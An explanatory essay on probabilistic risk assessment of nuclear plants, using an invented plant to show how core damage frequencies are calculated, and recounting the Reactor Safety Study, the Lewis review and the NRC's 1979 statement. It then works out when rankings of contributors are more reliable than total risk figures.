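# Absolute risk figures and relative rankings in probabilistic risk assessment

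## What a probabilistic risk assessment produces

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how likely a complex engineered system is to fail badly, and in what ways. Analysts apply it to nuclear power plants, spacecraft, waste repositories and incinerators for chemical weapons, mostly to study accidents too rare to count. They model the ways the system can fail, estimate how likely each is, and add up the estimates. Nuclear engineers outside the United States usually call the method probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), and other industries often call it quantitative risk assessment (QRA). The first comprehensive PRA of nuclear plants was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975.

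*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide written for the NRC, reduces the method to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The NRC's introductory web page, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, distinguishes three levels of assessment by how far they follow the consequences. Level 1 stops at damage to the reactor core, Level 2 continues to the escape of radioactivity from the plant, and Level 3 continues to injuries and contaminated land. Most arguments about total risk figures for nuclear plants concern the Level 1 result, the core damage frequency (CDF), which is the estimated number of core-damaging accidents per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

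### Event trees and fault trees

Analysts begin with a list of initiating events, which are disturbances that knock a plant out of normal operation, such as a pipe break, a fire or a loss of outside electricity. For each one they draw an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a system or human action can either work or fail. The NRC's glossary of risk terms uses the example of a skydiver, where the jump is the initiating event, the main parachute is the first fork, and the reserve is the second fork if the main parachute fails. The path on which both parachutes fail is an accident sequence, meaning an initiating event followed by the failures that turn it into an accident. NASA analysts draw the same kind of tree for spaceflight, with failure paths that end in loss of the mission or loss of the crew.

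Every fork needs a probability, but analysts cannot look one up for a system with many parts. Instead they build a fault tree, which runs in the opposite direction. They start from the failure at the fork, such as "no power from the backup diesels", and work down through the combinations of smaller faults that would cause it until they reach parts with usable failure records. A diesel generator is unavailable if it does not start, if it starts and then stops, or if it is down for maintenance. Any one of these is enough, so they meet at an OR gate, where analysts can roughly add small probabilities. The plant loses its backup power only if all the diesels are unavailable at the same time, so the diesels meet at an AND gate, where independent probabilities multiply. Fault trees are older than nuclear PRA. According to NASA, Boeing and Bell Labs developed them in the late 1950s and early 1960s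 to evaluate launch systems for nuclear weapons.

### An invented plant

This section illustrates the arithmetic with a hypothetical plant, which later sections also use. Its PRA has three accident sequences, while a real PRA can have thousands or even millions.

The plant loses its outside electricity supply 0.04 times a year, or about once in 25 years. The backup diesel generators should then start, and the probability that they all fail is 0.0025. If they do all fail, the plant is in a station blackout, without the power that its main cooling pumps need. The probability that nobody restores power in time is 0.2. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.00002, or 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, core-damage accidents a year. The frequencies of the other two sequences are calculated the same way. In one, a small pipe breaks and the emergency pumps fail to inject replacement cooling water. In the other, the plant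 loses its feedwater (the water that normally carries heat away from the reactor), the auxiliary feedwater system fails, and the operators do not manage to recover.

| Accident sequence | Initiating events per year | Failures that follow, with probabilities | Core-damage accidents per reactor-year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station blackout | 0.04 | Backup diesels fail (0.0025); power not restored in time (0.2) | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 67% |
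| Small pipe break | 0.003 | Injection fails (0.002) | 0.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 20% |
| Loss of feedwater | 0.1 | Auxiliary feedwater fails (0.0004); operators fail to recover (0.1) | 0.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 13% |
| Total | | | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |

The total is one core-damage accident in about 33,000 reactor-years, or about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, which is ordinary for an American plant. Siu and colleagues gathered recent estimates for 61 US reactor units and found a range from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a median of about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

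Analysts assume that initiating events occur at random, at a constant rate over the period under study, and that no event makes the next one more or less likely. If each later failure also has a fixed probability, a sequence's frequency is the initiating event's frequency multiplied by the probabilities of the later failures, and the CDF is the sum over all sequences. The probability at each fork must also account for what has already happened on that branch, since a pump that is reliable on a normal day may be much less so after an earthquake.

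### Where the inputs come from

Some inputs are based on decades of operating experience. Eide, Gentillon and colleagues, for example, collected the cases from 1986 to 2004 in which US plants lost outside power, and estimated how often this happens and how long it lasts, with separate figures for causes such as bad weather and grid faults. For a pump or a valve, analysts often start from an industry-wide failure rate and adjust it to the plant's own record by Bayesian updating, which gives that record more weight as it grows longer.

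Other inputs rely on expert judgement, because the event has rarely or never happened or because it depends on what people do under stress. In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003), George Apostolakis, a risk analyst at MIT and later an NRC commissioner, lists several things that analysts handled badly or not at all: operators who make an accident worse by doing the wrong thing, failures of digital software, design and manufacturing errors, and the influence of a poor safety culture. He adds that the models also leave out the ways crews improvise to get out of trouble. Judgement can therefore understate or overstate risk. Siu and colleagues note that the experts behind early PRAs estimated higher frequencies for initiating events than later statistics supported.

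Common-cause failure, the failure of several supposedly redundant parts for one shared reason, can dominate a result. Suppose that the invented plant has two diesels and that each fails independently with a probability of 0.02. The probability that both fail independently is then 0.0004, far below the 0.0025 in the table. Common-cause failure accounts for the remaining 0.0021. The NRC's glossary lists bad fuel oil, plugged radiators and faulty bearings as examples for diesels. A delivery of bad fuel disables both diesels at once, so having two doesn't help. An analyst who forgot about shared causes would put the blackout sequence at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, about six times too low, even with the correct failure probability for each diesel.

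### The range around the total

A total such as 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ does not show how well the analysts know its inputs, so they give each uncertain input a range of possible values instead of a single one. A computer draws a value for every input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution for the CDF. In a recent assessment of a two-reactor site, the NRC used the same draw for all events in a correlated group, because an analyst who has misjudged the failure rate of one valve has probably misjudged it for every valve of that type.

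Analysts often summarise the width of such a distribution by its error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. Siu and colleagues work through a case with a median CDF of 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, a 5th percentile of 10⁻⁶ and a 95th percentile of 10⁻⁴. The error factor is 10, so the CDF could plausibly be ten times higher or lower than the median. The mean, which the NRC compares with its guidelines, is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, at the 76th percentile, because the long upper tail pulls it up. So even when everyone agrees on the analysis, the headline number (the single total that an assessment reports, or "bottom-line number" to practitioners) depends on whether it is a median or a mean.

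Real assessments have reported narrower ranges than this example. In most of the full-scope studies from the 1980s that Siu and colleagues compare, the 95th percentile was roughly ten or more times the 5th, which means an error factor of about three or higher for a distribution of this shape. Those ranges are probably too narrow because they typically cover only uncertainty about the model's inputs. They leave out uncertainty about whether the model is right and about completeness, which is whether the assessment includes every accident sequence that matters.

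Such gaps can be large. Analysts long concentrated on reactors running at power, until a 1990 French study found that the CDF during shutdown and low-power operation could be comparable under some conditions. Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025) describe one of the broadest of these studies, which covers spent fuel as well as reactors, all internal and external hazards, and all modes of operation, though the NRC left out terrorism and sabotage.

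### Why nobody can check the total by watching one plant

A frequency of 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ a year corresponds to an average interval of about 33,000 years between accidents, but it does not mean that the plant will run that long and then have one. Siu and colleagues call an average interval of this length "a theoretical concept" because no plant will last that long. The frequency is useful chiefly for calculating the probability of an accident over a shorter period.

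Over 60 years of operation, the invented plant has a 99.8 per cent chance of never damaging its core. If the true frequency of core damage were ten times higher than the analysts estimated, that chance would still be 98.2 per cent. Sixty years without core damage would therefore give almost no reason to prefer one figure to the other. An observer would need about 10,000 reactor-years without core damage to reject the higher figure with 95 per cent confidence. Pooling the experience of many plants supplies more years, but it assumes that the plants are alike. Siu and colleagues reject that assumption because designs and sites differ and operators have made many safety improvements over time.

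Experience can correct many of the inputs one by one. If each plant loses outside power 0.04 times a year on average, a fleet of a hundred would lose it about four times a year, and engineers can test a diesel generator as often as they like. But this experience doesn't directly test the product of the inputs or the list of accident sequences.

### Four outputs

People who quote a PRA may be quoting any of four different results. Suppose the owner of the invented plant replaces one of the two diesels with a different make. This removes most of the shared causes of failure and cuts the probability of losing both from 0.0025 to 0.001. The frequency of the blackout sequence falls to 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ and the total to 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The table shows the assessment's results and what they would be if all the initiating events were actually ten times as frequent.

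| Output | As calculated | With initiating events ten times as frequent | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total CDF before the replacement | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ a year | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ a year | Absolute |
| Share and rank of station blackout before the replacement | 67%, first | 67%, first | Relative |
| Ratio of the new total to the old | 0.6 | 0.6 | Relative |
| Change in CDF | −1.2 × 10⁻⁵ a year | −1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year | Absolute |

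A relative result is a ranking, share or ratio that compares contributors, designs or options within an assessment. It has no units, and an error that multiplies every frequency by the same factor does not change it. Analysts use more refined relative results, called importance measures, to describe how much a single component matters.

The change in CDF is an absolute figure, since it is one total minus another and keeps their units. It is also the output most easily misclassified, because it compares two options and so looks relative. The distinction matters when a regulator sets a threshold, as the NRC's guidance does by treating an increase of 1 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year as the limit for a small change. If the owner asks for longer maintenance periods that raise the probability of losing both original diesels from 0.0025 to 0.0026, the CDF rises by 0.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is within the limit.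 If the plant loses outside power twice as often as the analysts think, the same request adds 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, which exceeds it. Siu and colleagues regard the change as less sensitive than the totals to many of the uncertainties in a PRA, since both totals come from nearly the same model, but this example shows that errors in the model can still affect it.

Practitioners disagree about how much to rely on the absolute figures. Apostolakis holds that analysts perform these assessments to understand how a system can fail and to prioritize the failure modes, "not to produce a set of ...". Siu and colleagues think it is a mistake to dismiss the numbers as meaningless and keep only the insights, or to focus on the mean CDF and ignore the accident sequences behind it. In their view, which output is more valuable depends on the decision being made. Both positions concern what a PRA is useful for. The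 following sections examine a stronger claim about accuracy, that the relative results of an assessment deserve more trust than its total.

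## How relative results came to be trusted over totals

Engineers were using fault trees for comparisons before anyone had completed a PRA of a nuclear plant. According to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, analysts in the 1960s had little failure data and could not rule out mishaps they had not thought of, so the overall probabilities they calculated could contain large errors. They therefore used the trees only to compare variations on a design.

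The totals produced in the 1960s gave good reason for caution. In the middle of the decade, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated US nuclear power, obtained two estimates of how often a reactor would have a major accident. A contractor working from sparse operating records could conclude only that such an accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate, which combined judgement with failure data, put the frequency between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. The AEC's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless. A few years later, General Electric put the chance that a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail at about one in 400 trillion, while AEC staff put it at one in 1,000.

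### The Reactor Safety Study and its press release

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to lead the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). Rasmussen warned at the outset that the final result would have "a significant lack of precision".

The AEC still wanted a total. Its researchers had estimated in a 1957 study that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people, but they had only a poll of experts to indicate how unlikely that accident was. Opponents of nuclear power emphasised the estimated deaths, and AEC leaders hoped that Rasmussen's probabilities would put them in perspective. Wellock recounts that a commissioner named James Ramey added a section comparing nuclear risks with those of cars, aeroplanes and lifts. This section became the executive summary, which far more people read than the study itself.

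The NRC had replaced the AEC as regulator by the time the final report came out in October 1975. In the accompanying press release, the NRC said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. It put the chance that a reactor accident would fatally injure a person living near a plant at one in five billion a year, and said that non-nuclear accidents causing comparably large property damage were about 1,000 times more likely than nuclear ones. The NRC's chairman at the time called the study "a soundly based and impressive work". Hendrie (1979), a later chairman, quoted the release at length in a statement he sent to Congress.

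A ratio such as 10,000 to one compares a calculated total with accident records from outside the assessment, even though it looks like a relative result. If the study's reactor frequencies were ten times too low, the true ratio would be 1,000 to one, because the records for air crashes and fires would not contain the same error. Critics attacked the executive summary for comparing well-measured risks with highly uncertain ones as if they were equally well known.

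The AEC had expected Rasmussen to confirm that a meltdown was about a one-in-a-million event. The body of his team's August 1974 draft instead put the overall accident frequency at one in 17,000 reactor-years. Surprisingly, the largest contributors were small pipe breaks, human errors and common-cause failures, rather than a burst reactor vessel or the major accidents that engineers designed plants to withstand.

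### The Lewis review

Representative Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee that oversaw the NRC, wrote to the agency with misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. The NRC responded in July 1977 by appointing a seven-member review group under Harold Lewis of the University of California at Santa Barbara. The group included past critics and defenders of the study, and after a year's work it published Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

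The group could not tell whether the study's core-melt probability was too high or too low, because it found errors in both directions and could not work out their net effect. Rasmussen's team had pushed the total up by giving operators no credit for improvising ways to stop an accident and by often choosing cautious values for uncertain inputs, as regulators do. But the team had also treated common-cause failure inadequately and might have missed important accident sequences, which would make the total too low.

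Lewis and colleagues were certain, however, that the study's error bands, a factor of five, were too narrow, though they could not say by how much. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and a failure to carry uncertainties consistently through the calculation. The study team had also examined only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without widening the uncertainty to allow for differences between the reactors.

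Lewis and colleagues directed their harshest criticism at a calculation of the chance that three adjacent control rods would all fail in a boiling-water reactor. A single rod fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴. For a lower bound, the study team assumed that the rods fail independently, which gives 10⁻¹². For an upper bound, they assumed that whenever one rod fails there is a 1 per cent chance that all three do, which gives 10⁻⁶. They then multiplied the two bounds and took the square root to get 10⁻⁹. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They found the lower bound absurdly low and saw no reason to assume that the upper bound was too high by the same factor. An ordinary average of the two bounds would have been about 500 times higher than the team's figure.

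The review group nevertheless judged the method of event trees and fault trees to be sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely. It also complained that the NRC had neglected the study's findings on the relative importance of different accidents. Rasmussen's team had identified small pipe breaks, human errors and transients (disturbances such as a loss of feedwater) as important contributors to risk, but the NRC had not given them matching priority in its research or regulation. The group could point to one case where the ranking had already been useful. The study had found that a check valve problem was the largest contributor to core melt in pressurised-water reactors, and by 1978 the reactors concerned had dealt with it.

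However, the group was unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to risk as the study claimed. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 had disabled several safety systems, yet readers of the study would not have identified fire as an important cause of accidents. The earthquake estimate relied on the same square-root procedure as the control-rod estimate. The group therefore had more confidence in the order of the contributors that the study had analysed closely than in its reasons for setting others aside.

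One member, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, dissented in two footnotes. He doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that the probability of core melt was "well below the limit set by experience". That limit was weak, because the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt, which rules out only frequencies above about one in 100 reactor-years at 95 per cent confidence. Some of his colleagues thought that overlooked sequences might at most multiply the study's result by a small factor, since anything worse should have produced warnings within a few hundred reactor-years. Von Hippel questioned whether analysts could be that confident about a system as complex as a nuclear plant, where the total has to cover unknown sequences as well as known ones. His footnotes concern only the total, and he did not dissent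 from the group's findings on relative importance.

### Whether the ranking had survived

Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) officials disagreed about what the review implied for the study's relative results. At a December 1978 meeting, recorded in the NRC's unofficial transcript *Briefing on Use of WASH-1400 by NRC Staff* (1978), Commissioner John Ahearne recalled Lewis saying that the uncertainties were too great for either absolute or relative use. A staff member then read out what Lewis had told the commissioners earlier. Lewis had once signed an American Physical Society study whose members lacked confidence in the absolute probabilities in WASH-1400 but saw merit in the relative ones, and he was now "personally moving away from that position". If one accident chain had an error band of a factor of 100, he said, "I don't see how one can assess its relative importance compared to the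 other."

The invented plant shows that his worry was reasonable. An analyst who forgets shared causes puts its station blackout at 0.32 × 10⁻⁵ a year instead of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, while the small pipe break stays at 0.6 × 10⁻⁵ and the loss of feedwater at 0.4 × 10⁻⁵. The total falls by a factor of 2.3, from 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. But the blackout drops from first place to last, and an owner who trusted the ranking would spend money on the pipes and ignore the diesels.

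The staff member presenting the briefing also defended the study, arguing that the review group could not have singled out small pipe breaks and human errors without giving some credence to the numbers behind them. He wanted the staff to keep using the estimates with care, while others at the agency opposed any use of them until the main inputs had been revalidated.

Hendrie thought the commissioners should follow the report that all seven members had negotiated, not their chairman's spoken remarks. He also distinguished between comparing one accident sequence with a quite different one and using the same data and method to compare two ways of arranging the equipment. He suggested that the uncertainties in the data largely cancel out in the second case, and Ahearne agreed that they were much less of a problem there.

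### The statement of January 1979

The commissioners settled the matter, at least officially, on 18 January 1979. In the statement that Hendrie sent to Congress, they withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and accepted that nobody should use the study's absolute values uncritically in regulation or public policy. They no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable. They also supported the extended use of PRA in regulatory decisions.

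It came with detailed instructions to the staff. Four of them, numbered 2a to 2d, set out how the staff could use quantitative risk assessment until further guidance was ready.

| Instruction | Absolute use | Relative use |
|---|---|---|
| 2a: comparing nuclear risks with other risks | Allowed only with an indication of the wide uncertainty, and a note that it is hard to be confident in estimates far below what experience has established | Not covered |
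| 2b: applying the techniques to accident sequences and subsystems | No absolute failure probabilities for subsystems unless the data are adequate and analysts can either quantify the uncertainties or support a cautious analysis | Allowed for ranking sequences or plant features that are similar enough for the comparison to survive a lack of data |
| 2c: using the study's event probabilities | Not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision | Allowed for comparing designs or requirements, if the staff explicitly consider the Lewis group's criticisms |
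| 2d: using the study's model of accident consequences | Not as the basis for licensing a particular site until analysts have refined and tested the model | Allowed if it is not the primary basis for the review and the staff explicitly consider the criticisms |

The instructions allowed absolute probabilities where the data were good, so an engineer with hundreds of recorded starts could still quote the chance that a diesel fails to start. They also placed conditions on every relative use. Practitioners often reduce this episode to the rule that one should trust the ranking and not the total, which leaves out both points. The condition of similarity in 2b is close to the distinction that Hendrie had drawn in December. It easily covers a comparison between two makes of diesel at the invented plant, but much less clearly covers one between a station blackout and an earthquake, where the data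 and the methods differ.

The commissioners also directed the staff to use the method for the tasks the Lewis group thought it suited best, such as evaluating new designs and setting priorities for research and inspection. The accident at Three Mile Island happened ten weeks later and became a test of the study's ranking.

### The industry's reply

The electricity industry disputed the finding that the total could be wrong in either direction. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American utilities' research body, had already published reviews of the study. It then sponsored a comparison by Science Applications, Inc. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* found that the two sets of reviewers agreed on most issues. They differed over accidents in which the reactor fails to shut down, and over whether the study's numbers were too pessimistic.

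Science Applications, Inc. concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and that, if it was too low, it was by a factor of less than four. If so, the public had even less to fear than the press release had suggested. EPRI's members owned nuclear plants and so had an interest in that conclusion. An EPRI employee, Walter Loewenstein, had also sat on the Lewis group when it said it could not tell whether the study's estimates were too high or too low.

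The contractor also found that the study's error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13, which supported Lewis more than it refuted him. The highest true value that the contractor's own figures allowed was nearly 50 times the value it considered most likely. The two sides disagreed about which way the total was wrong, but both thought it much less certain than Rasmussen's team had claimed.

### Risk-informed and risk-based decisions

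The NRC came to rely on PRA much more heavily over the next decade and a half, and in 1986 it adopted numerical safety goals. In a policy statement of August 1995, the commissioners called for more use of PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data could support it. They wanted PRA to complement the agency's deterministic rules, which require a plant to withstand specified failures however unlikely they are. They also wanted it to support defence in depth, the practice of providing several independent barriers so that safety never depends on just one.

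The statement endorsed importance measures, which are relative, alongside sensitivity and uncertainty analyses. It also told the staff to use the safety goals, which are absolute, when judging whether to propose new requirements for plants in general, while taking appropriate account of the uncertainties. It did not repeat the sharp contrast drawn in 1979 between absolute and relative results. The main safeguard against a bad risk estimate was now that regulators had to weigh it with other evidence.

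Practitioners call such a decision risk-informed, whereas a risk-based decision rests on the PRA's numbers alone. A regulator making a risk-based decision would approve the earlier request for longer diesel maintenance periods at the invented plant, because the calculated increase in CDF is within the limit. A regulator making a risk-informed decision would also ask whether the plant would still have enough independent backup power during maintenance and whether safety margins would remain adequate. If the plant loses outside power twice as often as the analysts think, the first regulator has approved a change that exceeds the limit, but the second could still have caught the problem by checking backup power and safety margins.

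Apostolakis relies on this distinction to defend the method against its critics. He concedes many of their objections about what analysts cannot quantify well, but replies that nobody should base safety decisions on the numbers alone. Engineers combine PRA results with traditional safety requirements, and he thinks critics should judge the method as it is used in that combination. He also regards independent peer review as essential. Inadequate peer review was one of the Lewis group's main complaints about the 1975 study.

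His argument is strongest for finding and prioritising failure modes. An assessment that leads engineers to a faulty check valve is useful even if its total is wrong by a factor of ten. But ranking failure modes still requires numbers, as the NRC's staff pointed out in 1978, and other evidence can correct a ranking only if it bears on the same failures. A regulator also cannot tell from a ranking whether the plant as a whole is safe enough, since a very dangerous plant and a very safe one can have the same ranking.

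## Why a comparison can be more reliable than a total

K. N. Fleming, a consultant who reviewed PRA practice for one of the NRC's advisory committees, guessed that more than 90 per cent of practitioners would agree that the insights from a PRA matter much more than its bottom-line numbers. In *Issues and Recommendations for Advancement of PRA Technology in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2003), he complained that plants rarely act on this belief, since the typical summary of an updated PRA offers little beyond the totals, a breakdown by initiating event and one or two bar charts. Whether a comparison is also more accurate than a total depends on how far the estimates being compared are wrong in the same direction and by the same factor.

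Suppose every accident sequence in the invented plant is really five times as frequent as the analysts calculated. The total rises from 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, above the whole range of recent American estimates. Each sequence's rank and share of the total stay the same, so an owner deciding what to fix would make the same choice with either set of figures.

Now suppose the analysts got only one number wrong. They gave the operators a 0.1 chance of failing to recover in the loss-of-feedwater sequence, when the true chance is 0.3. Correcting this raises the sequence's frequency from 0.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ a year and moves it above the small pipe break in the ranking, which stays at 0.6 × 10⁻⁵. The total rises only from 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, which hardly matters for a figure of this kind.

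### The general condition

Most real errors fall somewhere between these two cases, and a short formula covers the range. Let A and B be the estimated frequencies of two sequences. Assume that each is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This is the usual choice for quantities that could be wrong by a factor of several in either direction. Let sA and sB be the standard deviations of the two logarithms, and let r be the correlation between their errors. If r is 1, an underestimate of A always comes with a corresponding underestimate of B. If r is 0, the error in one says nothing about the error in the other. The logarithm of the ratio A/B is ln A − ln B, and its variance is

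Var(ln A − ln B) = sA² + sB² − 2 r sA sB

The first two terms add the uncertainties of the two estimates, and the last subtracts the uncertainty they share. An error factor of 10 corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.4. If A and B both have an error factor of 10, their ratio has an error factor of about 2.8 when r is 0.9, exactly 10 when r is 0.5, and about 26 when r is 0.

With equal uncertainties, then, the ratio is more certain than either estimate only if r is above 0.5. Each estimate's error has a part shared with the other estimate and a separate part of its own. The ratio cancels the shared part but keeps both separate parts, so it is more certain than either estimate only when the shared part is larger than the separate part, which requires r above 0.5. For example, an error factor of 10 with r at 0.9 combines a shared error factor of about 9 with a separate one of about 2.

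Practitioners, though, contrast comparisons with the total, which behaves differently from a single estimate because separate errors partly average out when estimates are added. If A and B are equally large and their errors are independent, their sum has an error factor of about 6 and their ratio has one of 26. If r is 0.9, the sum's error factor stays close to 10 while the ratio's drops to 2.8. The total is therefore more reliable than the comparison when the errors are independent, but correlation makes the total less reliable and the comparison more so.

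A comparison is less reliable when the two uncertainties are unequal, as Lewis warned the commissioners in 1978. If his very uncertain accident chain has an error factor of 100, the other chain has an error factor of 10, and the errors are independent, the ratio has an error factor of about 170, which supports his warning. Even with r at 0.9, the ratio's error factor is about 15, so the comparison is still less certain than the better of the two estimates. When one standard deviation is at least twice the other, no correlation can make the comparison more certain than the better estimate. In Hendrie's case, which compares two arrangements of the same equipment, the uncertainties are about equal and r is close to 1, so most of the error cancels.

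### The chance that an ordering is right

A decision-maker often needs to know only the order of two contributors. Suppose analysts estimate that A is three times as frequent as B. If the errors are unbiased, so that the estimated ratio is as likely to be too high by any given factor as too low, the bell curve gives the chance that A is in fact more frequent. With r at 0.9, the standard deviation of ln A − ln B is 0.63, and ln 3 is 1.10. The estimate is therefore about 1.75 standard deviations from a tie, and the order has a 96 per cent chance of being right. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, with the same error factor of 10 on each estimate.

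| Correlation of errors (r) | Error factor of the ratio | Order right if A looks 1.5 times B | Order right if A looks 3 times B | Order right if A looks 10 times B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 74% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 0 | 26 | 58% | 71% | 88% |

When errors are independent (r = 0), ranking two risks by a 1.5-fold difference in their estimates is barely more reliable than a coin toss. A tenfold difference is worth acting on in every row, although at r = 0 about one in eight such rankings would be wrong.

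In the invented plant, station blackout is estimated to be 3.3 times as frequent as the small pipe break, which is estimated to be 1.5 times as frequent as the loss of feedwater. If r is 0.9 for every pair, station blackout is fairly certain to rank first. But the order of the other two has only a 74 per cent chance of being right, so the full ranking has at most that chance too. The owner would be better off treating the pipe break and the loss of feedwater as tied for second.

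Borgonovo (2008), in *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, notes that a component falls into exactly one importance category if its inputs are fixed numbers. If the inputs are uncertain, it belongs to a category only with some probability, which Borgonovo proposes a way to estimate. Analysts can similarly estimate the probability that sequence A ranks above sequence B, using the simulations they already run to find the range around a total. They can record both frequencies for each draw of the inputs, and the fraction of draws in which A's is higher is the estimate.

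Baraldi, Compare and Zio warn in *Component Ranking by Birnbaum Importance in Presence of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2013) that analysts often ignore uncertainty when ranking contributors, and that the resulting ranking can be wrong in the unsafe direction. They had earlier suggested a criterion for ranking contributors when each one has a probability distribution, in *Importance measures in presence of uncertainties* (2008).

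The percentages in the table depend on the errors being unbiased, and there is some reason to doubt that they are. Fleming suspected that plants work hard to lower the calculated risk of their largest contributors, while nobody works as hard to check whether the estimates for smaller ones are too low. If he is right, the estimates would lie closer together than the true frequencies do, and some pairs would be in the wrong order. Drawing more samples from the same distributions would not reveal this bias.

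### Where shared errors come from

Much of the shared error in a PRA comes from shared data, such as one failure rate that analysts use for every pump of the same type. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, call the resulting link between estimates the state-of-knowledge correlation. They illustrate it with two valves in parallel, where the system fails only if both fail to open.

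Each valve has a mean failure probability of 1.5 × 10⁻³. An analyst who treats the two as independent multiplies the means and gets 2.3 × 10⁻⁶. But both valves have the same unknown failure probability, so the analyst should square it first and then average over its possible values. This gives 6.0 × 10⁻⁶, 2.7 times as high, because the average includes the possibility that this type of valve is unreliable and both are likely to fail. The variance of the result is about 50 times as large as in the independent calculation.

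Fleming reports that peer reviewers found this mistake in PRAs that had understated the frequency of large early releases of radioactivity by factors of three to ten. The accidents required two or more valves to fail, and the analysts had ignored that one failure rate applied to all the valves. Ignoring this correlation makes the total look too low and too precise, and it makes comparisons between sequences that use the same data look less certain than they are.

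Errors in shared data do not always cancel. Suppose the valves are five times as likely to fail as estimated from the records. A sequence that needs one valve to fail is then five times as frequent as estimated, and one that needs two independent valve failures is 25 times as frequent. The errors are perfectly correlated, but the ratio of the two estimated frequencies is still wrong by a factor of five. In the formula, r is 1 but sA is twice sB, so a difference remains after the subtraction.

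Two models can use the same number without having the same error. According to Fleming, most plants took their figures for common-cause failure from generic NRC estimates, even though plants differ in ways that matter, at least for diesel generators. If two plants use the same generic figure, comparing their blackout sequences cancels any error in the industry average but not each plant's departure from that average. Using one random draw for both plants would therefore treat their errors as perfectly correlated and overstate the reliability of the comparison.

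Shared errors come from methods as well as data. Fleming wrote that practitioners had not agreed on how to estimate the probability of even a single human error, so a team has to choose a technique and apply it throughout. If the technique makes operators look three times as reliable as they are, the frequencies of sequences that depend on operators will be underestimated together. Comparisons among those sequences will mostly hold, but comparisons with sequences that depend only on hardware will not. This is how the loss of feedwater could overtake the small pipe break in the earlier example.

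A single team also applies the same judgments to every sequence, such as how cautious to be when the evidence is thin, or its estimate of how long a core can go without cooling. The effects of these judgments tend to cancel in comparisons between sequences in one assessment, but not in comparisons between assessments by different teams.

At the other extreme, estimates of how often earthquakes and failed pumps cause accidents rely on largely different information. The earthquake estimate depends on where earthquakes start, how strongly the ground shakes at the site and how much shaking each part of the plant can survive, while the pump estimate depends mostly on maintenance records. An analyst could be badly wrong about the ground motion and still be right about the pumps, so r is probably close to 0. According to the table, a threefold difference between the two frequencies would then give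 the right order about 71 per cent of the time. That figure does not account for the tendency that Drouin and colleagues describe to analyse fires and external hazards more cautiously than failures inside the plant.

### Comparing a plant with its modified self

Comparing the same plant before and after a modification comes closest to the ideal case, because the two estimates share nearly every number. When the owner of the invented plant replaces a diesel, the frequency of lost outside power and the chance of restoring it in time stay the same, so both cancel from the ratio of the new blackout frequency to the old one. The ratio then depends only on the probability that both diesels fail, which falls from 0.0025 to 0.001.

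But those two numbers may be the least certain in the comparison, and their errors may be separate. The new make of diesel has its own failure record, which could be short. If the true probability after the replacement is 0.002, the total falls only to 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, and the owner gets a third of the expected improvement. Using the same model for both cases does not correct this error, because the error is in the part that changed.

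Fleming gives a real example, an analysis of how much the CDF would rise if plants inspected certain repaired pipe welds less often. He notes that only the uncertainties in the affected sequences count in such an analysis, because the rest cancel. The remaining uncertainty still spanned several orders of magnitude, since the analysts did not know well how often the welds fail, how much inspection helps or how likely a break is to lead to core damage. But almost the whole range lay below the NRC's guideline, so they could be more than 99.9 per cent confident that the increase was below it. That figure covers only the uncertainties that the analysts put into the calculation.

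### When a sequence is missing

All of this applies only to accident sequences that are in the model. Lewis and colleagues wrote that no set of event trees and fault trees can be complete in a mathematical sense, and asked instead for reasonable assurance that analysts had left out only small contributions. Drouin and colleagues noted that some omissions are deliberate, as when a plant has no earthquake model or when analysts disagree about how to represent ageing equipment. Others exist because nobody has recognised the danger. Analysts can often put an upper bound on the risk from a known omission, but for unrecognised ones the NRC relies on safety margins and other protections outside the PRA.

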